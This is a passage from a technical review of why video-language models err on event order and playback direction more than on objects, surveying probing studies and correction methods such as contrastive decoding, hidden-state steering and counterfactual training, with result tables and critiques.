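Language models with more than 70 billion parameters did much better with the captions, so the captions seem to have contained the necessary information. Li and colleagues concluded that the language model was the main bottleneck.

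The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on hundreds of examples of the exact distinction being tested and the full models were not. The probe was also an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. If the early features show a cat and the later ones show a person, an LSTM can learn that the cat came first, even if no single feature contains information about time. The high scores therefore show that the features identified what was in each frame and reached the language model in a usable sequence, but not that the encoder itself represented the order.

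The caption test is better evidence that the language models are at fault, because it requires no vision. Li and colleagues followed up by training LongVA-7B on questions about sequences of written image captions, without any video. The table shows the model's scores on TempCompass, a benchmark of questions about time in short videos.

| Questions about | Before (%) | After text training (%) |
|---|---|---|
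| Actions | 92.3 | 90.8 |
| Direction of movement | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| Speed | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| Event order | 54.3 | 65.9 |
| Changing attributes | 51.7 | 68.1 |
| Average | 55.9 | 61.2 |

Almost all of the gain is on event order and changing attributes, where a model can often find the answer by comparing separate frames. Scores on speed and direction, which depend on perceiving movement, barely changed. The training seems to have helped the model use visual information it already had rather than perceive more.

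Training LongVA on more of its original image-and-text data left the average at 56.0%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. Training on order questions raised the order score to 63.6% when the questions used captions, but only to 55.3% when the original images replaced the captions. The text-trained model also improved from 37.3% to 49.7% on the temporal reasoning questions of Video-MME, a general video benchmark, although that version was trained on a mix of the text questions and image data.

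These results may not apply to current models. The language models that failed the caption test date from 2024 and had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues expected stronger language models to gain less from the training.

### Telling whether a clip runs backwards

A more demanding test asks whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) used 212 three-second clips of events that look wrong in reverse, such as snow falling from a roof, and played each one both ways. People scored 89.2%, though the test included only clips on which people largely agreed. GPT-4.1 scored 60.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9% and GPT-5 56.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so Gemini's improvement over chance was about a quarter of the human improvement.

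Most models were biased towards answering "forwards", and GPT-4o gave that answer for 87% of the clips. Giving GPT-4.1 all 30 frames per second instead of two raised its score only from 57.3% to 60.6%, so sparse sampling was not the main problem. More reasoning did not help Gemini, which scored 61.1% at its lowest reasoning setting and 58.7% at its highest.

Han and colleagues used the same clips to look for the stage where the model fails. They trained probes on about 169,000 clips from another collection and applied them to seven encoders. Two of the encoders are versions of InternVideo2, from before and after it was trained to match videos with text.

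| Encoder | Design | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA-H | Video-centric | 88.8 |
| V-JEPA-L | Video-centric | 85.0 |
| InternVideo2 before text matching | Video-centric | 81.1 |
| InternVideo2 after text matching | Video-centric | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | Frame-centric | 50.7 |
| DINOv2 | Frame-centric | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL's encoder | Frame-centric | 49.5 |

The best probe was almost as accurate as people, so a vision encoder can represent direction. Probes on the frame-centric encoders performed at chance, as did those on InternVideo2 after it was trained to match text descriptions. Direction could still be decoded from the middle layers of this InternVideo2 version, but accuracy fell sharply after layer 25 and was near chance by the last layer. Training an encoder to match descriptions may make direction harder to decode.

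Han and colleagues then connected the earlier version of InternVideo2 to a language model and trained the projector and language model on questions about direction. The table gives results for three projectors at two limits on the number of visual tokens.

| Projector | 256 tokens (%) | 1,024 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | Near chance | Near chance |
| Merges time steps | 78.8 | 91.8 |
| Keeps every time step | 92.0 | 95.1 |

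The encoder was the same throughout, so the difference came from the projector. Han and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former disrupts temporal information. However, each projector learned from scratch in one pass through the data, and the Q-Former might have done better with longer training.

Information that a probe can read may still be of little use to a language model. In the earlier version of InternVideo2, a probe read direction at nearly the human level from layer 15. But when Han and colleagues trained a language model on features from different layers, its accuracy rose sharply only at layer 25.

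Their best model combined this encoder with a projector that keeps every time step and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 98.1%, well above the human score, but part of its training footage came from the same collection as the test clips, so the test videos resembled ones it had trained on. The same design scored only 50.7% when its training included about a million general examples but none about direction. The model therefore had to learn to use the temporal information that the design preserved.

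### Direction that fades inside the language model

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* also reports probes for direction at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers used 1,300 videos of 5 to 15 seconds, each with a reversed copy.

| Stage | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1 |
| Projector | 71.3 |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2 |
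| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9 |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4 |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0 |

A similar probe for camera movement, with four options and a chance level of 25%, scored 39.3% at the encoder and between 32% and 37% at every later stage. REVEAL concludes that the encoder barely represents camera movement, whereas it does represent direction of play, but priors override that information inside the language model.

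The 20-point drop from the encoder to layer 26 is measured between probes with different kinds of input. At the encoder and projector, the probe received features from every time step. In the language model, it received only the last visual token, which can draw on all the earlier ones. The drop from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18 is more reliable, because both probes had the same kind of input. With 400 test videos, the sampling error is about five points either way, so this drop is probably real, and the last two scores are consistent with chance.

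It is less clear that priors caused the drop, because the probe shows only that direction became hard to read from one token. The information could still be in other tokens, or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

*Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to suspect that temporal information is lost in other tokens. The study blocked particular connections inside Qwen2.5-VL and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. The results suggest that temporal information first passes between frames, then collects in the last frame, and then moves into the question's tokens. After that, the model relies on those tokens, and blocking the output's direct access to the video has little effect. *SPOD* (2026) attributes a similar sequence to *Map the Flow* (2025), which also blocked connections in video models.

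If this account is right, the last visual token might lose the direction after passing it on. Probing the question's tokens at layers 18 and 26 would test this, but REVEAL did not include that test. Some other information about time survives to the final layers, such as the counts of repeated actions that Khoshnoodi and Bargal's probes recovered there.

REVEAL tests more directly whether a question can make a model ignore the video. The researchers replaced a real video with a black one and measured how much Qwen2.5-VL's predictions for its first word changed, where zero means no change. The change was 4.27 when they asked what was happening, but 0.48 when the question listed cooking steps in their usual order and asked for the last action. Replacing the video with random noise gave 1.98 and 0.10 for the same two questions.

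The model's first word depended much less on the video when the question suggested an answer. Part of the difference may come from the format, because the question about cooking was multiple choice, which leaves few plausible first words whatever the video shows.

### Why two probes of the same encoder disagree

Han and colleagues' probe scored 50.7% on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, while the REVEAL probe scored 73.1%. Much of the difference may come from how the probes treat frame order.

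Suppose a video shows someone filling a glass, and the encoder's features record only how full the glass is in each of four frames: 0, 1, 2 and 3. In reverse, the features are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The REVEAL encoder probe puts the features of each time step in a fixed place and learns a separate weight for each place. With the weights −3, −1, 1 and 3, it gets:

Forwards: (−3 × 0) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (3 × 3) = 10

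Backwards: (−3 × 3) + (−1 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (3 × 0) = −10

The probe can therefore tell the two apart perfectly, although no single feature contains information about time. The order comes from the fixed places, just as it comes from the LSTM's reading sequence in Li and colleagues' test.

Han and colleagues describe a probe that uses attention pooling, which combines all the features into one:

pooled feature = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

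Here *v* is a transformed version of each feature and *a* is its weight. The weights depend on what the features contain, not on their position in the sequence. Reordering the terms does not change the sum, so the filling glass and its reversal give the same result. This probe can detect direction only if the individual features already contain information about timing or movement.

This also explains why so many of their scores are close to 50%. If an encoder processes each frame separately and adds no timing information, a clip and its reversal have the same pooled feature. The probe therefore gives both the same answer, which is right for exactly one of them. DINOv2, which was designed for still images, scored exactly 50.0%.

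Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is almost as insensitive to order, according to other measurements in REVEAL. It joins neighbouring frames in pairs but applies nearly identical filters to both, so it mostly averages them. REVEAL also measured no attention between different time steps in any of the encoder's 32 layers, but an appendix contradicts this by describing some of those layers as attending to the whole video. If the measurement is right, the encoder's features capture what each moment looks like but little about when it happened, which would be consistent with both probe scores.

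Han and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their probe scored 49.5% on InternVideo2 after text matching, but a language model trained on the same encoder's features reached 73.1% with the projector that keeps every time step. Despite the low probe score, the features must have contained enough information to work out direction when the projector kept them in order.

The data differ too. REVEAL's training and test videos come from the same pool, while Han and colleagues tested their probe on a different collection from the one they trained it on. REVEAL's videos are also longer, and some show processes such as assembly, where the first and last frames look quite different. Such videos may be easier to classify from a few still frames.

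Qwen2.5-VL scored 49.3% after Han and colleagues trained it on direction questions without changing its encoder. Matta and colleagues also failed to get it above chance, with up to 5,000 training examples from the same collection as the test clips. These results are harder to explain, because Qwen2.5-VL's language model receives the frames in order and should be able to learn direction from them. Either the language model could not learn to use the sequence, or the sequence contains too little information about these clips. Running the REVEAL encoder probe on Matta and colleagues' clips would help show which.

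The first explanation would mean that the encoder's features are sufficient and the failure occurs later in the model, while the second would mean that the model needs an encoder that represents movement.

A language model can make some use of frame order even without an encoder that represents time. Each token in a language model draws only on earlier tokens, so the features of a late frame can include information from an early one, but not the reverse. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL relies on this asymmetry more than on its position markers. Reversing the markers lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than two points, while reversing the frames lowered it by up to 15 points. Some drop is expected from reversing the frames, because the correct answer may change.

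### One frame at a time

A model could receive frames in order and still represent them as separate pictures. *CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for this with the logit lens, which passes features from a middle layer through the model's final output step to see which words they are closest to. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training.

The logit lens, which maps a model's internal features to words in its vocabulary, showed words for objects and actions mainly in the middle and late layers of video models from the LLaVA and Qwen families. In a video of someone standing up, the features stayed close to words for sitting after the person had started to rise, and only gradually moved towards words for standing. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent one frame after another, with a lag, and not the change itself. The evidence is limited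 because it consists of selected examples, and because the logit lens could miss a representation of change that has no simple counterpart in the model's vocabulary.

They also rearranged the frames of videos about which the models had answered correctly. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

| Change to the frames | LLaVA-OneVision, video version (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small local swaps | 97.0 | 89.6 |
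| Shuffled | 79.3 | 89.1 |
| Reversed | 54.4 | 79.4 |

Both models performed better on shuffled frames than on reversed ones, although shuffling destroys the order more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models combine evidence across frames and weight later ones more heavily, which would make reversal especially harmful because it moves the end of the event to the beginning. But some of the answers that changed under reversal may be correct for the reversed video.

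Information about objects is easier to locate than temporal information. Zhang and colleagues replaced the visual tokens covering the object that a question was about, 354 on average, with neutral ones. A LLaVA-NeXT model then answered only 17.3% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 89.3% when they replaced 900 random tokens. The gap is this large partly because they kept only questions that the model got wrong when they hid the object. Still, a model can find an object in one group of tokens, while the order of two events depends on a relation between groups.

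Zhang and colleagues also tested whether certain attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens, help the language model combine frames. They strengthened the output of heads that drew on many frames spread across the video. The largest gain on TempCompass was 2.4 points, for Qwen2.5-VL with 16 frames, and came from strengthening heads in layers 20 to 25. This suggests that some useful information about time is still available after the layers where direction was no longer detectable with the REVEAL probe.

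The gain is small, however. It fell to 0.8 points with 32 frames, and an image-trained LLaVA model got worse when the researchers strengthened the same layers. All the published scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with a test of 500 questions. If so, the best result is 12 more correct answers. The researchers also tried six groups of layers, so the best group's result may be partly due to luck.

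### From direction to event order and recall

Detecting whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards is a different task from identifying which of two events came first. In the soup video, a model could fail to detect that a clip of the cook salting the water runs backwards and still identify that the salting came before the lid went on, because it would only need to recognise the two events in separate frames and keep the frames in order. Another model could judge direction correctly but get the order wrong because it never received a frame of the salting.

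The two abilities are loosely connected in Han and colleagues' trained models. The table compares two of these models with versions not trained on direction. TVBench is a broader benchmark of questions about time, and its action-sequence questions come closest to testing event order.

| Language model | Training on direction | Direction of play (%) | TVBench overall (%) | TVBench action sequence (%) |
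|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 50.7 | 41.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 98.1 | 42.8 | 73.9 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 48.6 | 40.1 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 94.8 | 41.4 | 68.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 47.4 points on direction but only 0.7 points on action sequences. If failing to perceive direction were the main cause of errors about order, fixing it should have helped much more. Mistral's gain of 4.1 points on action sequences suggests some benefit, but this is also small compared with its gain on direction.

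Receiving only 16 frames per video may also have held these models back. Han and colleagues show one failure in which the sampled frames missed the evidence. Other training methods may transfer better. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) rewarded models for interpreting forward and reversed videos differently, and report that their largest gain on standard video benchmarks was more than 10%.

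The probes for direction used clips of at most 15 seconds, and Li and colleagues' models received only eight frames from videos of two or three joined clips. None of these tests shows whether a model keeps track of two events several minutes apart with many similar events between them, and they provide even less evidence about episodic recall. If a model cannot identify where a cook put the peeler, the encoder's features may lack the location, or a few tokens may contain it but the language model fails to find them among thousands. A probe trained on tokens from the moment the cook put the peeler down could distinguish these cases.

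The studies also do not probe for objects and event order in the same videos, at the same stages and with the same kind of probe. They therefore cannot show that models lose information about order more often than information about objects, which would have to be true for these losses to explain the gap in benchmark scores. Researchers outside Google and OpenAI cannot run these probes on Gemini or GPT models because the models' internal features are not public.

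## Attempts to reduce temporal errors, and what they reveal

Repairing a model's errors can show which stage causes them, whereas probing shows what information the model contains. If priors override the evidence, weakening them should raise scores on event order. If the model uses the wrong frames, selecting better ones should raise those scores. Researchers need to measure scores on objects as well, because a repair helps explain why models do worse on order than on objects only if it improves order more.

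A fix can also work as intended but do little to improve a model's ability to order events. Han and colleagues' time-preserving projector, combined with training on playback direction, let a model judge almost perfectly whether a clip was running backwards, but its score on action sequences barely changed.

### Checking answers with outside tools

Luo and colleagues, who created Dr.V-Bench, also built Dr.V-Agent, which checks a model's answer and sends back corrections:

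1. GPT-4o lists the objects, events and causal claims in the question and answer.
2. Two object detectors search the video for the objects.
3. If the question involves time, two models that specialise in locating events estimate when each one happens.
4. If it involves causes, two video models describe the relevant part of the video.
5. The language model DeepSeek R1 compares this evidence with the answer, and the original model uses the feedback to revise it.

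The table shows the results that Luo and colleagues published for objects and for the sequence of events.

| Model | Objects, before → after (%) | Sequence, before → after (%) | Gap, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 → 95.2 | 68.8 → 76.4 | 12.5 → 18.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 76.6 → 89.2 | 64.0 → 70.9 | 12.6 → 18.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 54.8 → 76.8 | 39.0 → 51.0 | 15.8 → 25.7 |
| VideoChat2 | 41.9 → 65.4 | 28.5 → 41.4 | 13.4 → 24.0 |

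Object and sequence scores rose for every model, but object scores rose more, so the gap between the two widened. GPT-4o eliminated 81% of its shortfall relative to people on objects and 37% on sequence.

The tools for locating events may be worse than the object detectors. *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?* (Jin, Zou et al., 2026) compiles published results for such tools. Grounded-VideoLLM, one of the two that Dr.V-Agent uses, correctly located only 36.4% of events in a test on short indoor videos. A tool this inaccurate would often give GPT-4o the wrong times. But GPT-4o also gained 14.2 points on relations between events, which depend on the same tools, so weak tools may not be the whole explanation. Giving the model correct event times, written by people, would help to settle this, because any remaining errors would have to come from how the model uses the times.

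The published scores by question type may be too unreliable to support either view. For all four models, the gain on objects is 1.83 times the gain on sequence. Luo and colleagues also tested Self-PEP, in which a model corrects itself without outside tools. Its effects on objects and sequence have the same ratio for all four models, even though it made LLaVA-NeXT-Video worse on both. Most other question types also change in fixed proportions. Eight separate measurements would not agree this closely, especially with only 200 questions about sequence. The pattern suggests that the scores by type came from a formula rather than separate tests. If so, the wider gap is not evidence about objects and order.

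Luo and colleagues also write that the agent compares the order of events with "the expected sequence based on the ground truth". If that means the answer key, the agent would do worse on new videos, where it has no key.

### Letting a model choose its frames

The agent in *EVA* starts with the question and the length of the video, but no frames. It chooses a time range, a number of frames and a resolution, examines the frames, and then answers or requests more. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first to imitate a larger model's searches, then to prefer good searches to bad ones, and finally to earn rewards for correct answers. On multiple-choice questions, a correct answer earned the reward only if a copy of the original model could also answer correctly from the last frames the agent had chosen, which made lucky guesses less likely to be rewarded.

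If models mix up events because they receive too few frames of the right moment, EVA should make this mistake less often. On ELV-Halluc, the benchmark that uses details borrowed from other events in the same video, EVA's hallucination ratio was 5.0%, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The benchmark also scores objects and actions separately.

| Changed detail | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, borrowed (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, invented (%) | EVA, borrowed (%) | EVA, invented (%) |
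|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 17.5 | 30.7 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Action | 13.0 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 |

For objects, the difference in scores between borrowed and invented details almost disappeared, but nearly half of that change came from EVA doing worse on invented objects. For actions, EVA improved on both kinds of detail. Averaged over the two kinds, Qwen scored 7 points higher on objects than on actions, while EVA scored 5 points higher on actions than on objects.

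This is a rare case of a fix that helps with events much more than with objects, but the evidence is weak. EVA's scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing on these pairs, and Gong and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.6% when they ran EVA on the same benchmark. The extra training may also have helped in ways unrelated to choosing frames. Testing the original Qwen model on the frames EVA chose would separate the two effects. None of these questions directly tests the order of events.

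### Subtracting what the model expects

Contrastive decoding is a way to weaken priors without retraining a model. The model processes the video twice, once intact and once in a damaged form. With the damaged video, the scores it gives to possible next words depend more on its expectations. The method subtracts some of those scores from the original ones:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the intact video − α × score with the damaged video

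The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that in the soup video the cook puts the lid on before salting the water, which is not the usual order. With the intact video, the model gives "salt first" a score of 2.0 and "lid first" 1.8, so it answers wrongly. With the damaged video, the scores are 2.0 and 1.0. If α is 1, the adjusted scores are:

Salt first: (2 × 2.0) − 2.0 = 2.0

Lid first: (2 × 1.8) − 1.0 = 2.6

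The model now gives the right answer. The intact video had raised the score for "lid first" by 0.8, which was too little to overcome the prior.

*SEASON* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) disrupts temporal information by blending each frame's features with the average over all frames at each layer of the vision encoder. The objects remain recognisable, but the frames become harder to tell apart. The method also creates a second damaged version by adding visual noise. For each word of the answer, it gives more weight to the type of damage that causes the larger change in the model's attention across frames.

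The table compares scores before and after this correction. VidHalluc tests event order, while VideoHallucer uses paired yes/no questions both about time and about objects and their relations.

| Model | VidHalluc, event order (%) | VideoHallucer, time (%) | VideoHallucer, objects and relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.0 → 77.5 | 52.5 → 55.5 | 56.5 → 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.0 → 77.7 | 46.5 → 49.5 | 62.0 → 63.5 |
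| LLaVA-Video-7B | 38.0 → 50.3 | 61.5 → 62.0 | 60.0 → 60.5 |

The gains on VidHalluc were large, up to 24.5 points. On VideoHallucer, where the comparison with objects is fairer, the gains on temporal questions were at most three points, and the gap between objects and time did not consistently narrow. For LLaVA-OneVision, it grew from 4.0 to 7.5 points. All three models also got slightly worse at VidHalluc's questions about scene changes.

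Wu and colleagues' comparisons raise doubts about whether the large gains come from correcting expectations about time. Using only the noisy video as the contrast raised LLaVA-OneVision's event-order score from 53.0% to 75.7%, almost as much as using only the video with blended frames (77.7%). Noise obscures the order of events, but its effects aren't specific to time. Using a shuffled video, which disrupts the order but leaves every frame intact, gave 52.3%.

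Some of the gain may come from correcting a bias in how the model answers, which might be a tendency to name whichever event the question lists first. Contrastive decoding weakens any preference that stays the same when the video changes, whether it concerns how people cook or which option comes first. Correcting an answering bias would explain why the gains are so large on one test and so small on others. Researchers could check this by swapping the order of the events in the question.

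The baseline scores also suggest that the test set-up matters a great deal. *CounterVid* reports that unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.7% on VidHalluc's event-order test, higher than the 77.7% the same model reached with Wu and colleagues' correction. *CounterVid* used up to 32 frames and Wu and colleagues used eight, but frame count is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since *SPOD* reports 59.2% with 16 frames. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain much of the rest. A correction that gains 19 points in one set-up might therefore gain much less in another.

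### Strengthening signals inside the model

*SPOD* starts from the idea that a model's internal features already contain the evidence about time but that the model makes too little use of it. The method changes the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model chooses its next word:

1. It finds the frames whose features differ most from those of the rest of the video.
2. It calculates how the features change from each frame to the next, giving those frames more weight, and finds the four main directions of change.
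3. It finds four other directions from the features of the text, which are meant to represent priors and static content.
4. It splits the hidden state into a part along the directions of change, a part along the text directions, and a remainder.

It then recombines them:

new hidden state = 1.2 × change part + 0.5 × text part + remainder

On VidHalluc's event-order test, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 59.2% to 68.2%, VideoLLaMA2 from 58.2% to 70.7% and Video-LLaVA from 46.8% to 66.5%. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose only from 84.0% to 85.7%. Wu and colleagues' method added 8.7 points for LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which was also less than it added for the smaller version of that model. Such corrections may help stronger models less.

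If the model were underusing its evidence about time, strengthening the change part alone should help. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by only 2.5 points. Weakening the text part alone added 0.6 points, and doing both added 9.1. *SPOD* does not establish why the combination helps so much more than either change alone.

The directions of change may also contain less information about order than the method's description suggests. In the soup video, the features might move one way along a line when the lid goes on and the opposite way along the same line when it comes off. Stretching the hidden state along that line strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, right or wrong. The method could still help if the model usually favours the right order, but too weakly to outweigh other signals.

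The improvement also isn't specific to event order, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained more on VidHalluc's multiple-choice questions (12.6 points) than on event order. *SPOD* does not report a separate score for identifying objects, so the results don't show whether the gap narrowed. The method weakens features that *SPOD* describes as mainly static content, including the identity of objects, so it could narrow the gap partly by making answers about objects worse.

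### Training on altered videos

*CounterVid* tries to train models to attend to what changes. It takes one frame from a real video, uses generative models to make several three-second clips that continue from it, each with a different action, and joins the clips in different orders. The people and setting stay the same, so a model can't identify the action or order from the background.

The training uses two kinds of comparison. In a text comparison, the model learns to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one for the same video. In a video comparison, it learns to give an answer a higher probability when shown the matching video than when shown a similar video that doesn't match. About 70% of the 26,167 training examples are video comparisons.

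*CounterVid* compares recognising actions with putting them in order, but does not test object identification separately. The table gives the scores on yes/no questions about new clips made in the same way.

| Model | Recognising an action, before → after (%) | Ordering actions, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.2 → 80.7 | 57.8 → 72.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 75.4 → 81.1 | 53.0 → 84.7 |

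Ordering improved much more than recognition. For Qwen, the difference between the two fell from 20.4 points to 8.0, and InternVL3 ended up better at ordering than at recognition. The researchers trained only the language model and the part that connects it to the vision encoder, so the encoder's features must already have contained enough information to support the better scores. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model can get better at event order by training on text alone.

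It is less clear that the training worked by overcoming priors, because text comparisons alone produced most of the gain. They raised Qwen's score on ordering to 67.4% (64% of the full gain) and InternVL3's to 80.9% (88%). If the main problem were that models ignore the video, video comparisons should provide most of the benefit.

The extra training may partly have taught the models how to answer particular kinds of question. Qwen's score rose from 16.5% to 43.8% when it had to arrange a list of actions in order, but only from 70.3% to 72.2% when it described the order in its own words. Before this training, it may therefore have known the order more often than its list answers showed. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because a lenient grader could overlook ordering errors in a free description.

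The method also improved results on ordinary videos. Qwen's score on VidHalluc's event-order test rose from 82.7% to 90.5%. Its average on VideoHallucer, which covers several kinds of hallucination, rose only from 54.1% to 55.7%. The training clips are too short to show whether the method would help a model find and order events that are minutes apart.

### More reasoning and less looking

If models perceive events correctly but compare them badly, reasoning for longer should help. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested the effect of longer reasoning on still images. They interrupted three reasoning models at different points and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose during the early reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

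GPT-5 sorted the wrong answers from Vision-R1, one of the models, and attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic. Tian and colleagues report that the model had given the right answer at an earlier point in 32% of the perception errors, although elsewhere they call this share a majority. They take this as a sign that the model first perceived the image correctly and then reasoned its way to a wrong answer. But checking the model's answer at several points gives it several chances to be right by luck. Five independent guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time.

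A more convincing test showed the models the image again during reasoning. The models paid less attention to the image as their reasoning went on. Reinserting it at four points restored some of that attention and raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. Neglecting the image therefore seems to cause some errors, though not most of them. These tests used no video, so they cannot show whether reasoning affects errors about event order and errors about objects differently.

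Longer reasoning did little to reduce temporal errors on video in the 2026 tests described earlier. It made Qwen3-VL-8B worse on week-long recordings, and it did not improve event ordering on TOC-Bench or Gemini's event counts.

Training a model to reason can still help it answer questions about time. *EVA* includes results on Video-Holmes, a benchmark of questions about short suspense films, for three other video models trained with reinforcement learning. Given 32 evenly spaced frames, these models scored between 34.5% and 40.5% on timeline questions, compared with 30.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. EVA scored 44.5%, so up to nearly three-quarters of its advantage over Qwen might come from this kind of training rather than from choosing which frames to view. The benchmark has no object identification task.

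Xue and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, which rewards a model for interpreting forward and reversed videos differently, offers a more direct comparison. Wu and colleagues tested the resulting version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

- On VideoHallucer, its score on time rose from 46.5% to 55.0%, while its score on objects and relations fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. The gap shrank from 15.5 points to 5.5.
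- On VidHalluc, its score on event order fell from 59.0% to 57.8%.

The first result is what one would expect if training on direction fixed a weakness specific to time. The second result makes it doubtful that the improvement extends to event order in general.

### How a model expresses time

A model may encode roughly when something happened and still output the wrong time. Most video models write times as ordinary text, such as "from 52.0 to 63.0 seconds", while others use special time tokens. A third approach, continuous decoding, adds a small network that maps the model's hidden state to a probability distribution over positions in the video. The mean of this distribution gives the start or end time.

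Jin and colleagues examined the errors of three published models on short indoor videos, counting an answer as wrong if it overlapped the correct time range by less than half. For VTimeLLM, which writes times as text, 61.4% of the errors did not overlap the correct range at all. The figure was 54.1% for TRACE, which uses time tokens, and 29.3% for DisTime, which uses continuous decoding. Most of DisTime's errors were ranges that covered part of the event but were too long or too short.

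These percentages understate the difference because DisTime also made fewer errors. VTimeLLM's published accuracy on this test is 27.5% and DisTime's is 60.3%. If those figures apply to the same answers, about 45% of all VTimeLLM answers were wholly misplaced, compared with about 12% of all DisTime answers. But the two systems use different language models, vision encoders and training data, so the format may not be the cause of the difference.

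To isolate the effect of output format, Jin and colleagues trained five small models with each of the three formats, using the same videos, frozen vision encoders and number of frames (32 per video). The largest, Molmo2-8B, located 25.6% of events when it wrote times as text, 37.1% with time tokens and 66.8% with continuous decoding. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 41.8% with continuous decoding. This suggests that the models' features contain more information about timing than appears in their written answers.

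However, the three formats may not have had equal information. The continuous decoder predicts a position relative to the whole video, and a program converts this to seconds using the video's true length. The other two formats require the model to produce the time in seconds, and the published prompts do not include the length. With 32 evenly spaced frames, the tenth frame comes about 9 seconds into a 30-second video and about 90 seconds into a five-minute one. A model could therefore recognise the right frame but give the wrong time because it did not know the video's length. Using relative positions in all three formats would remove the continuous decoder's advantage.

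Jin and colleagues did not measure object accuracy or ask which of two events came first, so their results are not direct evidence about the gap. A model can answer that the cook salted the water before putting the lid on without stating any times. The format matters more for systems such as Dr.V-Agent, which use estimated times to check the order. An estimated time range that is a few seconds too long will seldom reverse the order of two events that are far apart, but a completely misplaced range can.
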